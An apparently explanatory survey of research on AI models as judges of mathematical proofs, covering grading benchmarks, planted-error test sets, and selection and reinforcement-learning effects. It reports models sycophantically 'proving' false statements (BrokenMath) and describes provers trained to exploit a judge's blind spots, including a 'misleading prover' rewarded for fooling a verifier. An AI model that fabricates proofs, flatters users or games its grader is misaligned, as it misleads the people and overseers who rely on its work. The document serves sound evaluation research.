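GPT-5.2 Pro made fewer mistakes than DeepSeek-V3, even though its pass rate was further from the experts'. About one in six of the proofs GPT-5.2 Pro passed was wrong by the experts' standard. Llama 4 Maverick accepted three quarters of the wrong proofs. It gave only about 64 fewer wrong verdicts than the 323 that would have resulted from passing every proof.

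Bias also varied by subject. Several judges were lenient in combinatorics, but in complex analysis DeepSeek-V3 and Grok 4 marked 0.14 and 0.15 below the experts, who tended to accept omitted routine steps that the judges penalized. This can distort comparisons between systems. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed all the differential equations problems but only 27.3% of the combinatorics problems. A judge that is lenient in combinatorics will hide much of that weakness, and averaging over more combinatorics proofs won't correct the bias.

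Switching to the course-specific rubric had little effect on the marks. GPT-5.2 Pro's correlation with the experts on single proofs went from 0.69 to 0.67, and the share of wrong proofs that Llama 4 Maverick accepted went from 74.8% to 72.1%. *QEDBench* concludes that judges largely follow their own standards whatever the rubric requires. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the experts never marked by the course-specific rubric, so a judge that followed it perfectly should have disagreed with them more.

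The judges also had to give a mark before writing any justification, so a model with no hidden reasoning stage had to mark a proof without first working through it. This may have understated how well some judges can mark. In other runs, judges could write a critique, sometimes before the verdict. They often described a substantial flaw and then passed the proof or gave it too high a mark, so lack of space to reason cannot be the only cause of the poor marking.

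### Wrong proofs that pass in VerifierBench

A judge can also reject a wrong proof for a bad reason. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used VerifierBench, a set of 888 AI-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level, to measure how often this happens. Experts read each proof to the end and separated fatal errors from those a minor correction would fix. Judges received the problem and the proof and gave a verdict with reasons. A second model compared those reasons with the experts' analysis, and this model's assessments agreed with human ones 96.7% of the time.

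The main measure, balanced F1, is the harmonic mean of the share of right proofs accepted, a, and the share of wrong proofs rejected, r:

balanced F1 = 2ar / (a + r).

The harmonic mean stays low if either share is low, so a judge can't score well by accepting nearly everything. The results, from July 2026, include these:

| Judge | Right proofs accepted | Wrong proofs rejected | Balanced F1 | Wrong proofs rejected for sound reasons | Balanced F1 with reasons |
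|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 78.9% | 73.3% | 76.0 | 55.1% | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 74.1 | 55.8% | 65.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 82.5% | 66.9% | 73.9 | 51.5% | 63.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 64.4 | 39.1% | 55.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 95.2% | 38.7% | 55.0 | 32.0% | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 54.4 | 35.0% | 51.0 |

The best score, 65.1, reflects both verdicts and reasons. On verdicts alone, GPT-5.5 led with 76.0, but in about a quarter of its correct rejections, its reasons did not match the experts'. This matters a lot to a student or an AI system that will use the judge's comments to repair a proof, though hardly at all to someone who only wants to discard bad proofs.

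These rates would probably be better on an ordinary collection of proofs. The researchers built VerifierBench by having a smaller model judge each proof several times and favouring proofs on which its verdicts varied. The test therefore measures how well judges handle doubtful cases, not how often they err in general.

The lack of a reference solution probably made the judges more lenient too. GPT-OSS-120B accepted 61% of the wrong proofs here, compared with 18% of the wrong olympiad proofs in Grayzel's study. The harder mathematics and the selection of doubtful cases must account for part of the difference.

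### Why judges accept wrong proofs

*QEDBench* tested whether judges reward proofs for looking like mathematics by correlating each judge's marks with the density of LaTeX, the code that produces mathematical symbols. The correlation was 0.17 for Qwen 2.5 Max, 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick and slightly negative for GPT-5.2 Pro. A correlation of 0.17 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in marks. The reported correlations also don't account for the quality of the proofs, and better proofs may contain more formulas.

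Another result supports the suspicion more directly. When a solver timed out, its submission sometimes consisted of the problem statement followed by an error message. The experts gave these submissions 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro repeatedly gave them 0.25 or 0.5, both failing marks. In one case, its explanation attributed the credit to the problem context and formatting, though it produced the explanation after the mark, so that may not have been the cause.

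Judges' favouritism towards their own model family explains little of the leniency. After allowing for the experts' marks and each judge's general strictness, the researchers found that judges marked proofs from their own family between 0.014 lower and 0.033 higher. The marking scale was not the cause either, because lenient judges remained lenient when they could only pass or fail a proof.

Judges also accept wrong proofs because they fill the gaps themselves. To test whether different instructions would help, Naik and colleagues had an AI agent write twelve prompts, each telling the judge to look for errors in a different way, and tried them on 140 flawed olympiad proofs. For nearly every proof, at least one prompt led GPT-OSS-120B to the error. With the strictest prompt alone, the model found the error in only 108. The judge could therefore usually find the error, but did not look for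 it when given only a general instruction.

That result probably overstates how well the judge would do on new proofs, since the agent refined the prompts on the same 140. The reference annotations of errors also came from GPT-5 Mini, and the researchers checked only 15 of them by hand. Still, GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model for which nobody had tuned the prompts, found an error in 137 of the 140 proofs, and 85% of the errors it found matched the annotations.

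A judge might also miss a flaw because it can't solve the problem. Kong and colleagues compared eleven models, some of them the same model at different settings, as both provers and judges on 31 doctoral-level problems. Models that wrote better proofs also tended to reject more wrong proofs for sound reasons (rank correlation 0.78). But they tended to accept fewer correct proofs, so proving ability was only weakly related to balanced F1 (correlation 0.21).

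Claude Opus 4.8 was an exception, ranking third as a prover on these problems but only seventh at rejecting wrong proofs. GPT-5.5 seldom made reasoning or structural errors in its own proofs, yet such errors accounted for 99 of the 112 wrong proofs it accepted across VerifierBench. A strong prover may reason correctly itself and still miss errors in another writer's proof. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to compare each judge's errors on problems it can solve with its errors on problems it can't, which a correlation across models does not do.

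None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5 as a judge. Both can prove much harder results than the models in VerifierBench, so they may well reject more wrong proofs, but the example of Claude Opus 4.8 is a reason not to assume they will.

Training can make a judge much less lenient. Kong and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model on about 2,000 expert annotations, rewarding it for sound reasons as well as correct verdicts. On 94 proofs not used in training, the share of wrong proofs it rejected rose from 51.6% to 77.0%. Accepting a proof only if all eight runs accepted it raised this to 85.0%. The share of correct proofs it accepted ended at 79.4%, slightly above the original 76.1%. GPT-5.5 rejected 80.0% of the wrong proofs in this small sample but accepted only 63.2% of the correct ones.

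The balance of right and wrong proofs in the training data affected the model's grading. Most of the difficult proofs that the experts annotated were wrong, and at one stage, training on more of them left the model accepting only 56.8% of correct proofs. It had become better at catching errors partly because it rejected more proofs of every kind. The researchers fixed this by adding about 1,200 repaired proofs.

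### Judges that err towards strictness

GPT-5.5 has a similar fault without this special training. It rejected 95 correct proofs in VerifierBench, 94 of them for something harmless, such as a conventional omission, an equivalent formulation or a choice of notation. On the 31 doctoral-level problems, it accepted barely half of the correct proofs. It also accepted more than a quarter of the wrong proofs in the full set, so just making it more lenient or stricter would reduce one kind of mistake but increase the other.

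On the olympiad solutions in Grayzel's study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a marking bias of −0.79 points out of 7, compared with +0.51 for Gemma-4-31B and almost zero for GPT-OSS-120B. Both large biases kept their direction when the judges marked the same solutions again. On ProofBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rejected 39% of the correct proofs and GPT-OSS-120B rejected 14%.

When Naik and colleagues used a prompt that required judges to check proofs step by step, most models accepted almost no flawed proofs, but they rejected so many correct ones that GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy fell by 27.3%. They may have rejected correct proofs because a judge that examines one step at a time can overlook a later part that resolves an apparent problem.

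Automated judges sometimes seem too strict because they apply different standards from the experts, not because they misread the proof. Grayzel had GPT-5.5 re-mark 15 proofs that the experts had passed but at least one of the three inexpensive judges had failed. Without seeing the earlier marks, GPT-5.5 failed 8 of the 15. In the disputed cases generally, its verdict tended to depend on one technical point, such as whether a contestant may cite a classical theorem without proving it.

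Combining strict and lenient judges can bring their average bias close to zero, but it helps less with flaws they all miss. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on the graders used in AI training, reports that nine frontier judges are worth only about two independent votes because their errors are correlated. If every pair of judges had the same error correlation ρ, nine votes would be worth 9/(1 + 8ρ) independent votes, so a value of two would imply a ρ of about 0.44.

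## Proofs with a planted flaw and the marks they receive

A tester who puts an error into a correct proof knows where the flaw is, what kind of mistake it is and, given a marking scheme, roughly how many points to deduct. Without that knowledge, comparing judges' verdicts won't reveal a flaw they all miss, and expert marks won't reveal it either if the experts missed it too. The tester can also produce cases that are rare in ordinary collections, such as a proof that is perfect except for a single missing step.

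### What a missing leaf should cost

The complete proof that every tree on n vertices has n − 1 edges earns all 7 points under the scheme given earlier. A tester can bring it down to different marks by spoiling different steps:

| Step in the correct proof | Points | To get 6 | To get 4 | To get 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tree with one vertex has no edges | 1 | Keep | Keep | Keep |
| Every tree with at least two vertices has a leaf | 3 | Keep | State it without proof (−3) | Delete it (−3) |
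| Remove a leaf from any tree on n + 1 vertices, and a tree on n vertices remains | 2 | Don't check that the rest is still connected (−1) | Keep | Attach a new vertex to a tree on n vertices instead (−2) |
| Apply the assumption and count the extra edge | 1 | Keep | Keep | Keep |

The last column produces the flawed induction, which should therefore get 2 out of 7. If a judge gives it 6, the tester can read the judge's written assessment to see whether the judge missed the gap or noticed it and thought it minor.

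A tester who plants a flaw knows for certain what is wrong with the proof, but still needs experts to confirm the mark. A strict grader might also withhold the final point and give the proof a 1, because the edge count now applies only to trees built by attaching a vertex.

### How the TROJAN study made its 48 solutions

Ospanov and colleagues used this method in their October 2026 study, TROJAN, which is named after an automated version of the procedure. They took correct solutions and marking schemes for the six 2025 USAMO problems from MathArena. For each new solution, they chose a target mark at random and planted errors in the parts of the proof that earn the points to be lost. They penalised errors in the foundations more heavily because these usually spoil later steps too.

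In one example, from Problem 1, the task is to show that, given k and d, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d for every sufficiently large odd n. The correct solution finds a formula for each digit and shows that the k rightmost digits are large enough. It also notes that nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ, so there are no other digits to check. The planted version leaves out this last remark and should get 6 points, but a judge that supplies the remark without thinking about it will give 7.

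The full set contains 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors, 8 computational slips and 6 incomplete justifications. Another six entries are labeled "none", presumably for solutions left correct. If so, the other 42 solutions contain 71 errors, or about 1.7 each.

Two experts then marked all 48 solutions independently, with the problem, the scheme, the correct solution and the altered one side by side. They gave the same mark 58% of the time, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of 0.76, and were more than two marks apart on only about three solutions. Afterwards they discussed their disagreements and settled on one mark for each solution. An automated judge has to match this consensus mark, not the mark the writer intended.

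### Planting errors automatically

Writing such solutions by hand is slow, so Ospanov and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 do it in a loop:

1. The model receives the problem, a correct solution, the marking scheme and a score profile, which lists how many points the new solution should earn on each item of the scheme.
2. It writes the solution. Where the profile gives full points it may copy or paraphrase the correct proof, and elsewhere it plants an error.
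3. Under a separate prompt, the same model marks the result item by item, compares the marks with the profile and suggests changes.
4. It revises the parts that earn too many or too few points, and returns to step 3.
5. The loop stops when the model has accepted the solution in two consecutive rounds, or after five rounds at most. A rejection resets the count.

The prompt ties the size of each error to the number of points it should lose. To lose 1 point of 3, the model might leave an edge case unchecked. To lose all 3, it has to omit the whole argument or apply a theorem whose conditions don't hold. It must also choose errors that a competent student in a hurry could make.

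The researchers tried 13 combinations of limits on acceptances and rounds, and had experts mark ten solutions from each. They chose two acceptances and five rounds, which gave the closest agreement between the intended marks and the experts' marks (QWK 0.88). With so few solutions, the highest of 13 results is probably partly luck, and agreement was lower in a larger check.

That check was an audit of 50 solutions, each marked by two experts. The QWK between the intended and expert marks was 0.78. The intended mark was exactly right for 67% of the solutions, within one point for 83% and within two for 90%, so about one in ten was wrong by at least three points. The two experts, by comparison, never differed by more than one point.

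The loop produced 200 solutions to problems from four contests: the 2025 and 2026 USAMO, the 2025 IMO and the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students. If the audit is representative, about 20 of them have labels that are off by three points or more. Having the same model accept a solution twice does little to prevent this, because a model that misjudges how many points an error should lose will probably do so again. The researchers call the 200 solutions Trojan-Bench(S), for synthetic, and the 48 handmade ones Trojan-Bench(H).

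### The marks that judges gave

The main comparison tested 14 judges on the 48 handmade solutions, both with a reference solution and marking scheme and without them. No judge reached a QWK of 0.70 even with both. The highest value was 0.69, for the average of 16 marks by DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Without them, the highest was 0.53, for the average of 16 marks by GPT-5-mini. These are some of the results when each judge marked a solution 16 times and the most common mark counted:

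| Judge | QWK with both | QWK with neither | Bias with both | Bias with neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.65 | 0.49 | +0.10 | −1.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.64 | 0.38 | +0.63 | −0.06 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.63 | 0.42 | −0.54 | −1.35 |
| GPT-5 | 0.62 | 0.47 | +0.98 | −0.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.52 | 0.40 | +1.23 | −0.13 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.48 | 0.51 | +1.35 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | 0.33 | +1.38 | +1.58 |
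| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | 0.42 | +2.15 | −1.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.03 | +3.06 | +0.79 |

The DeepSeek and Claude models in the table ran with their reasoning mode on. Without reasoning mode, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a QWK of only 0.29 with both inputs and gave marks about two points too high.

In single runs with both inputs, Kimi K2.5 marked too generously, with a bias of +2.24 points, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash marked too strictly, with a bias of −0.69. Grayzel measured a similar bias of −0.79 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on ordinary olympiad solutions, so the model's strictness does not seem to depend on who made the errors.

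The direction of the bias also depended on whether judges had the reference and scheme. The average bias across all 14 judges was +1.48 with them and −0.51 without them, and ten judges switched between too generous and too harsh. (An appendix to the study reverses the sign convention and so describes this shift backwards.) The average size of the errors was 2 points in both conditions. But the reference and scheme helped judges rank the solutions more accurately, raising the average correlation with the experts' marks from 0.39 to 0.50.

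A marking scheme made judges more generous to solutions with planted flaws, although it made o3 less generous to weak proofs in ProofBench. The difference may come from how the flawed solutions were made. A solution with a planted flaw keeps the outline of the correct proof, often in the same words, so a judge that looks for each item in the scheme will find something that resembles it.

Kimi K2.5 did this with one solution to Problem 6, which is about sharing out cupcakes arranged in a circle. The correct proof sets up a graph and applies Hall's theorem, which gives the condition for matching everyone in one group with their own partner from another. The version with the planted flaw defines the graph wrongly, so applying the theorem no longer proves anything about the problem, and the experts gave it 0. Without the scheme, Kimi K2.5 called the construction a fundamental misunderstanding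 and gave the solution 0.69 on average. With the scheme, it accepted the same construction as "a viable reformulation" and gave 7 every time.

GPT-5-mini made a subtler mistake on a solution to the same problem. Using the scheme, it recognised that the graph was wrong and that the later steps relied on it, but still gave those steps partial credit. It gave an average mark of 5.62 with the scheme and 0.75 without it.

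Ospanov and colleagues chose these cases because the gap between the two conditions was unusually large, so the cases are not typical. But they show that a high mark doesn't always mean the judge overlooked the error. They also help explain why three of the smaller or weaker judges, GPT-5-mini, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-8B, had a higher QWK without the reference and scheme.

### Making the model defend every mark

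Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave the same mark in all 16 runs for 38 of the 48 solutions, so a majority vote was no better than a single run. To get more varied assessments, Ospanov and colleagues designed MABGrader, which has a model generate an argument for each possible mark from 0 to 7 and then chooses among the arguments.

The first stage consists of eight separate calls. In each, the model must assume that the solution deserves a certain mark and justify that mark as well as it can. In the second stage, the same model rates a justification's fairness from 1 to 5, and the program converts the rating to a number between 0 and 1. The program allows 16 ratings in total and allocates them among the justifications.

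This is a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who faces several slot machines and has to find the best one without wasting too many coins on the others. MABGrader first has each of the eight justifications rated once. At each later round t, it picks the mark g with the highest value of

average rating of g + c·√(2 ln t / N),

where N is the number of ratings that g has had so far. The second term is larger for marks with few ratings, so the program returns to them occasionally in case the first rating was unlucky. The constant c controls how often it does this, and the researchers set it to 0.25.

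Suppose that the justification for a mark of 2 always gets the top rating, 1, and the next best justification gets 0.75. After the first eight ratings, the program rates the justification for the 2 three more times, for a total of four. At round 12 the values are 1 + 0.28 = 1.28 for the mark of 2 and 0.75 + 0.56 = 1.31 for its rival, so the rival gets a second rating. Marks with poor first ratings are not rated again.

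MABGrader gave 0 to another flawed solution to the cupcake problem, matching the experts' mark. Gemini 3 Pro Preview usually gave this solution 6. When the model had to defend a 0, it argued that applying a valid theorem to the wrong graph earns no marks. To defend a 6, it had to claim that the student had corrected the definition halfway through without saying so, and nothing in the text supported this.

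The published comparison uses four models. For the baseline, each model marked every solution 16 times with ProofGrader's prompt, and the most common of the 16 marks was used. The root-mean-square error squares each difference before averaging, so large mistakes count more.

| Judge | QWK, baseline | QWK, MABGrader | Root-mean-square error | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.66 | 0.66 | 2.14 → 2.06 | −0.71 → −0.60 |
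| Kimi K2.5 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 2.84 → 2.65 | +2.21 → +0.20 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.46 | 0.63 | 2.41 → 1.96 | +1.33 → +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.41 | 0.57 | 2.99 → 2.15 | +1.89 → −0.98 |

Ospanov and colleagues summarise this as a 26.4% improvement in QWK. That is the average of gains of about 30%, 37% and 39% for three models and no gain for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which was already the best judge. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, using a separate reward model to pick one of the 16 assessments gave a slightly lower error or a smaller bias, depending on the reward model.

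The other results have exceptions too. Qwen3.5-27B went from marking nearly two points too high to marking one point too low. Kimi K2.5 lost almost all of its bias, but its individual marks were still far from the experts', so its high and low errors were mostly cancelling out. No model reached 0.70.

Most of the benefit seems to come from writing a justification for every mark, not from the bandit formula. When Qwen3.5-27B rated each of the eight justifications five times without the formula, it reached a QWK of 0.56, compared with 0.57 for the full method. The formula does save computation, since the full method used 16 ratings instead of 40.

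Part of the improvement may also come from a built-in preference for low marks, which helps judges that are too generous, as three of these four were. On one solution to Problem 5, the rater found two readings of an algebraic error equally fair: a slip of the pen, worth 7, and a real gap, worth 5. MABGrader returned 5, the experts' mark, because it breaks ties in favor of the lower mark. The study's main text says instead that the program breaks ties at random, in which case it would have matched the experts by chance.

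The researchers also chose c = 0.25 by testing five values on the same 48 solutions. This probably made little difference, since the QWK for DeepSeek-V4-Flash stayed between 0.61 and 0.66 for all five. On the synthetic set, MABGrader again did better than a majority vote for each of the three models tested. It needs a reference solution and marking scheme, because both the justifications and the ratings rely on them.

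### How much 48 solutions can show

The 48 solutions cover only six problems, an average of eight each. A judge that misunderstands one problem can go wrong on every solution to it, so the set contains less independent evidence than its size suggests. Even if the solutions were independent, the experts' exact agreement of 58% would have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The difference between a judge at 0.69 and the threshold of 0.70 is meaningless, and the difference between 0.69 and the experts' 0.76 could also be due to chance.

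However, 0.76 is too low a benchmark for the judges, because it compares two experts who both make errors. The judges had to match a mark the two experts had agreed on after discussion, which should contain fewer errors. By the earlier calculation, a perfect judge could reach about 0.93 against the average of the two experts' marks. The judges' real shortfall may therefore be larger than it looks, though its size is uncertain.

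The problems and their solutions have been public since early 2025, so a judge may have been trained on the official solutions. This could help it detect a missing step or make it more likely to fill the step in from memory. The most recent judges included DeepSeek's V4 models, from April 2026, and the models that have since solved research problems may do better.

A more basic limitation is that the study measures marks, not the reasons for them. Suppose three judges read the flawed tree induction, which deserves 2. The first misses the gap and gives 7. The second finds it but takes off only 1 point, giving 6. The third gives 2 because it dislikes the notation. QWK treats the first two almost alike and counts the third as perfect. None of the study's seven measures shows how often a judge found the planted error, or how often it passed a solution that should have failed.

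Many of the solutions test partial credit more than the detection of a decisive flaw. A solution to Problem 1 loses only one point for the missing remark, and First Proof would probably have passed it with minor revisions. A low QWK on this set therefore doesn't imply that a judge accepts wrong proofs. Testing for that would require proofs with a single decisive flaw, each paired with the unaltered proof, and a record of the judge's verdict and reasons. The unaltered proofs are needed because a judge that fails every proof would catch every planted flaw. Only about six of the 48 solutions in this set seem to be free of errors, which is too few to measure false rejections.

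### Do planted errors resemble natural ones?

Ospanov and colleagues compared the handmade solutions with 48 synthetic ones to the same USAMO problems. The handmade set was slightly harder for the judges, whose QWK averaged 0.07 lower on it, but judges that did well on one set mostly did well on the other. The exception was DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had a clearly lower QWK on the synthetic set. The comparison suggests that a model can plant errors much as people do. It can't show that either kind of error resembles the mistakes of someone trying to solve the problem, because all the errors were planted.

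A better comparison uses ProofBench, whose proofs contain the natural mistakes of AI solvers. Given a reference solution and marking scheme, and with reasoning mode off, Qwen3.5-27B had a QWK of 0.80 on ProofBench but only 0.36 on the USAMO solutions with planted errors. The smaller Qwen3.5-9B had 0.70 and 0.02. A high QWK is easier to reach on ProofBench because its marks are widely spread, with many near zero. But the larger model's root-mean-square error, which doesn't depend on the spread in this way, was also much lower on ProofBench, at 1.81 points compared with 2.98 on the USAMO solutions.

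The most likely reason is that many natural failures are easy to recognise, since at least half of the proofs in ProofBench achieved little or nothing. A planted error usually sits in the middle of an official solution that is otherwise correct and well written. A judge's score on planted errors is therefore a poor guide to how it will mark an ordinary batch of attempts, and vice versa.

Training on planted errors also made judges better at marking natural ones, which suggests that the two kinds of error have something in common. After Ospanov and colleagues trained both Qwen models on the synthetic solutions, the root-mean-square error on ProofBench fell from 2.29 to 1.50 for the smaller model and from 1.81 to 1.44 for the larger. QWK rose from 0.70 to 0.79 for the smaller model but only from 0.80 to 0.81 for the larger.

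Both models had been too generous, so training could have improved them just by making them mark more strictly. The average squared error is the square of the bias plus the variance of the errors, so the effect of the change in bias can be measured separately. It explains about 40% of the improvement for the smaller model and 13% for the larger. The rest came from marks that followed the experts' more closely from one proof to the next. This is fairly good evidence that planted and natural errors overlap somewhat, although practice in using a marking scheme could also explain part of the closer agreement.

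Other studies are less encouraging. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) planted calculation errors in GPT-4's solutions to mathematics problems. It also examined 74 of the model's natural errors, and only seven were calculation errors. GPT-4 is now an old model, but the same check would be useful for any set of planted errors, because a tester can easily choose a type of mistake that solvers seldom make.

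*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) found that training models on planted errors did not teach them to correct themselves. To compare planted errors with errors that a model had made itself, the researchers cut off a chain of reasoning just after its first error and checked whether the model noticed and corrected it. Correcting one's own reasoning is a different task from marking someone else's proof, so the result doesn't contradict the improvement on ProofBench, but it suggests that practice on planted errors may not carry over.

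Testers can try to make the errors more realistic by starting from AI-written proofs instead of official solutions. *FormalRewardBench* (2026), which plants errors in proofs written for a computer to check, argues that this captures realistic failures because models wrote both the original proofs and the altered versions. That makes the style realistic, but the prompt still determines the kind of error. Some of its prompts also ask for comments that defend the faulty step, or for a long, sophisticated-looking but wrong proof. These features help test whether presentation sways a judge, however common they are in practice.

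The case for planted errors gets stronger as solvers improve. First Proof's referees found AI solutions that were meticulous in the routine parts and vague at the hardest step. Such solutions are much more like an official solution with one argument removed than like the hopeless attempts of early 2025. Planted errors let testers study these proofs without waiting for solvers to produce them and experts to find the gaps. But a tester normally chooses an error without knowing whether a particular judge will miss it, while a model trained to mislead that judge would learn which errors the judge misses. A judge that catches planted errors may therefore still be fooled by solutions produced to win its approval.

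### Asking for proofs of false statements

Testers can also make the statement false instead of planting an error in the proof. Any purported proof of a false statement contains an error, so testers know the proof is wrong without having to find the error. This means an expert does not have to read each proof, whereas planted errors still require that check.

Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *BrokenMath*, used this method to measure sycophancy, a model's tendency to accept a user's false claim. They collected more than 600 problems from 2025 contests and had GPT-5-mini alter each one, using the correct solution to make sure the new statement was false. An IMO medallist then improved the wording and discarded altered statements that were meaningless or too easy to recognise as false. Of the 504 problems left, 321 had originally asked for a proof and 183 for a final answer.

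One USAMO problem, for instance, asks for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root, and the altered version asks for a proof that it has none. The researchers avoided statements that a quick calculation could refute, such as "every tree on n vertices has n edges," which is false for a tree with one vertex.

They gave the altered problems to ten models and had GPT-5-mini sort the responses. The worst outcome was a proof of the false statement. The best was a response that disproved it and recovered the original theorem, while in others the model did only one of the two. A majority vote over three runs of GPT-5-mini agreed with human labels on 95% of 250 responses. The models' results in October 2025 included these:

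| Model | Solved the original problem | "Proved" the false statement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.2% | 29.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.4% | 33.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48.2% | 37.5% |
| o4-mini | 43.8% | 46.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 48.4% | 70.2% |

On the problems that originally asked for a proof, GPT-5 accepted 47.7% of the false statements when it couldn't solve the original problem and 21.5% when it could. An automated judge decided which problems a model had solved, so this split is approximate, but the results suggest that models sometimes offered to prove the opposite of something they could prove. Telling a model to check the statement first reduced how often it accepted false ones, especially for DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate fell by 34 percentage points.

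*BrokenMath* mainly tests solvers, but one experiment also tested judges. Petrov and colleagues had each of two Qwen models write four responses to every problem, then judge its own responses in a knockout tournament to choose the best. This reduced the share of false proofs by only 5.4 percentage points for one model and 8.6 for the other. The judge often chose a proof of a false statement even when another of the four responses had avoided the trap.

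A judge could pass a test of this kind by recognising that the conclusion is false, without finding any error in the argument. The same judge could still accept the flawed tree induction, because its conclusion is true. Planted errors in proofs of true theorems therefore complement altered statements, since a judge can't detect such errors from the conclusion.

A test with only false statements also has a loophole, as *Euston* (2026) points out, because a model can get a perfect score by calling everything false. *Euston* therefore pairs each altered statement with the original and tests models on equal numbers of both, so that giving the same answer every time earns 50%. Petrov and colleagues addressed the problem by also reporting how many of the original problems each model could solve.

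The most recent scores come from BrokenArXiv, MathArena's tests with altered statements from research papers. In early April, Doroshenko (2026) listed GPT-5.4 in *AI Benchmark Digest* as the best of five models, with 36.6% on what appears to be the March edition. By May, GPT-5.5 had reached the 72% cited above. The two scores may come from different sets of statements, so part of the increase could reflect easier questions.

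## Solutions produced to win a judge's approval

Wrong but convincing proofs can also arise when nobody plants an error. This can happen when a system keeps the attempt its judge marks highest, or when developers use the judge's marks as the reward in reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high mark.

### Keeping the attempt the judge prefers

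Suppose a model can't solve a certain problem, and the judge wrongly accepts 5% of its attempts. If the model makes 50 attempts and the judge's errors are independent, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%.

One remedy is to judge each attempt twice and accept it only if it passes both times. Whether this works depends on how the errors are correlated:

| How the 5% error rate arises | At least one of 50 wrong attempts passes | The same, if each must pass twice |
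|---|---|---|
| Every reading of every attempt carries an independent 5% risk | 92% | 12% |
| 5% of wrong attempts fool the judge every time it reads them | 92% | 92% |
| On 5% of problems, the judge accepts every wrong attempt | 5% | 5% |

As with repeated marking, a second reading helps only against errors that vary from one reading to the next. If the judge instead misunderstands the whole problem, extra attempts add no risk, but all 50 may pass, and their agreement is then no evidence that they are correct.

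Real judges probably fall between these cases. A judge might accept 1% of wrong attempts on most problems but 41% on one problem in ten, which still averages 5%. The chance that it accepts at least one of 50 wrong attempts at a randomly chosen problem would be about 46%.

Selecting the attempt with the highest mark has a similar effect. Suppose 50 attempts all deserve 1 point out of 7, and the judge's errors average zero with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of the 50 marks will be about 4.4 on average, so the selected attempt gets about 3.4 points too many, even though the judge is unbiased across the whole batch.

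Using a judge to select proofs is still worthwhile if some attempts are right. If one attempt in 50 is right and the judge accepts 95% of right proofs and 5% of wrong ones, about 28% of the proofs it accepts over many problems will be right, compared with 2% of all attempts. ProofGrader's choices among sixteen proofs came close to the best available for the same reason.

### Selection in an olympiad system

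NVIDIA's Nemotron system, described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, writes 384 proofs of each problem in the first round and up to 192 revised ones in each of seven further rounds. Two differently trained versions of the model each judge every proof eight times, without a reference solution. The system accepts a proof only if it gets full marks in all 16 judgements.

The developers tested this rule on 300 proofs from 30 practice problems. They counted a proof as right if it got 7 out of 7 from an outside jury of three models: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The published rates imply that 177 of the proofs were wrong by this standard and 123 were right.

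| Rule for accepting a proof | Wrong proofs accepted | Right proofs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| All 8 judgements by the stricter version | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| All 16 judgements by both versions | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| At least 14 of the 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| At least 12 of the 16 | 25.4% | 30.9% |

The unanimous rule accepted 25 proofs, one for each of 25 problems, and two of them were wrong. One had only a small formal fault and got 6 from the jury. The other got 0, because an explicit counterexample refutes its conclusion. A third version of the model also gave this proof full marks eight times, so all 24 judgements missed the error.

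The test that produced the 1.1% figure favoured difficult, high-scoring proofs, so the figure does not apply to ordinary attempts. On the other five practice problems, the system ran all eight rounds, with up to 1,728 attempts per problem, and accepted none. If each wrong attempt had even a 1% chance of passing, independent of the others, the system would almost certainly have accepted a wrong proof on each of these problems. Most wrong attempts must therefore have had a much smaller chance.

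The attempts were correlated too. When the developers doubled one version's first-round attempts from 128 to 256, the number of problems with an accepted proof rose only from 13 to 14, and the jury's total score for the top-ranked proofs rose only from 135 to 139. Using about the same amount of computation for 64 attempts by the other version raised the total score to 159.

At the 2026 IMO, official graders gave the system 30 points, with full marks on four problems and 1 point each on Problems 3 and 6. The system's own judges had estimated a total of about 32, and the outside jury, drawn from three other companies, later made the same overestimate. Both gave too much credit for Problems 3 and 6, though the system's judges had not unanimously accepted either proof.

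### A game between two provers and a verifier

Developers can try to find a judge's weaknesses by training a model to exploit them, then training the judge on the results. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, did this at OpenAI with grade-school mathematics problems. A prover is a model that writes solutions, and a verifier is a judge that scores how likely each solution is to be correct. The game has three roles:

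| Role | What earns a reward |
|---|---|
| Helpful prover | A solution with the right answer that the verifier scores highly |
| Misleading prover | A solution with a wrong answer that the verifier scores highly |
| Verifier | Scoring solutions with right answers above those with wrong ones |

One model played both provers under different instructions. The verifier was much smaller, typically trained with about a thousandth of the prover's computation, to represent a person checking a more capable system. In each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on solutions from provers in earlier rounds, then trained the provers against it.

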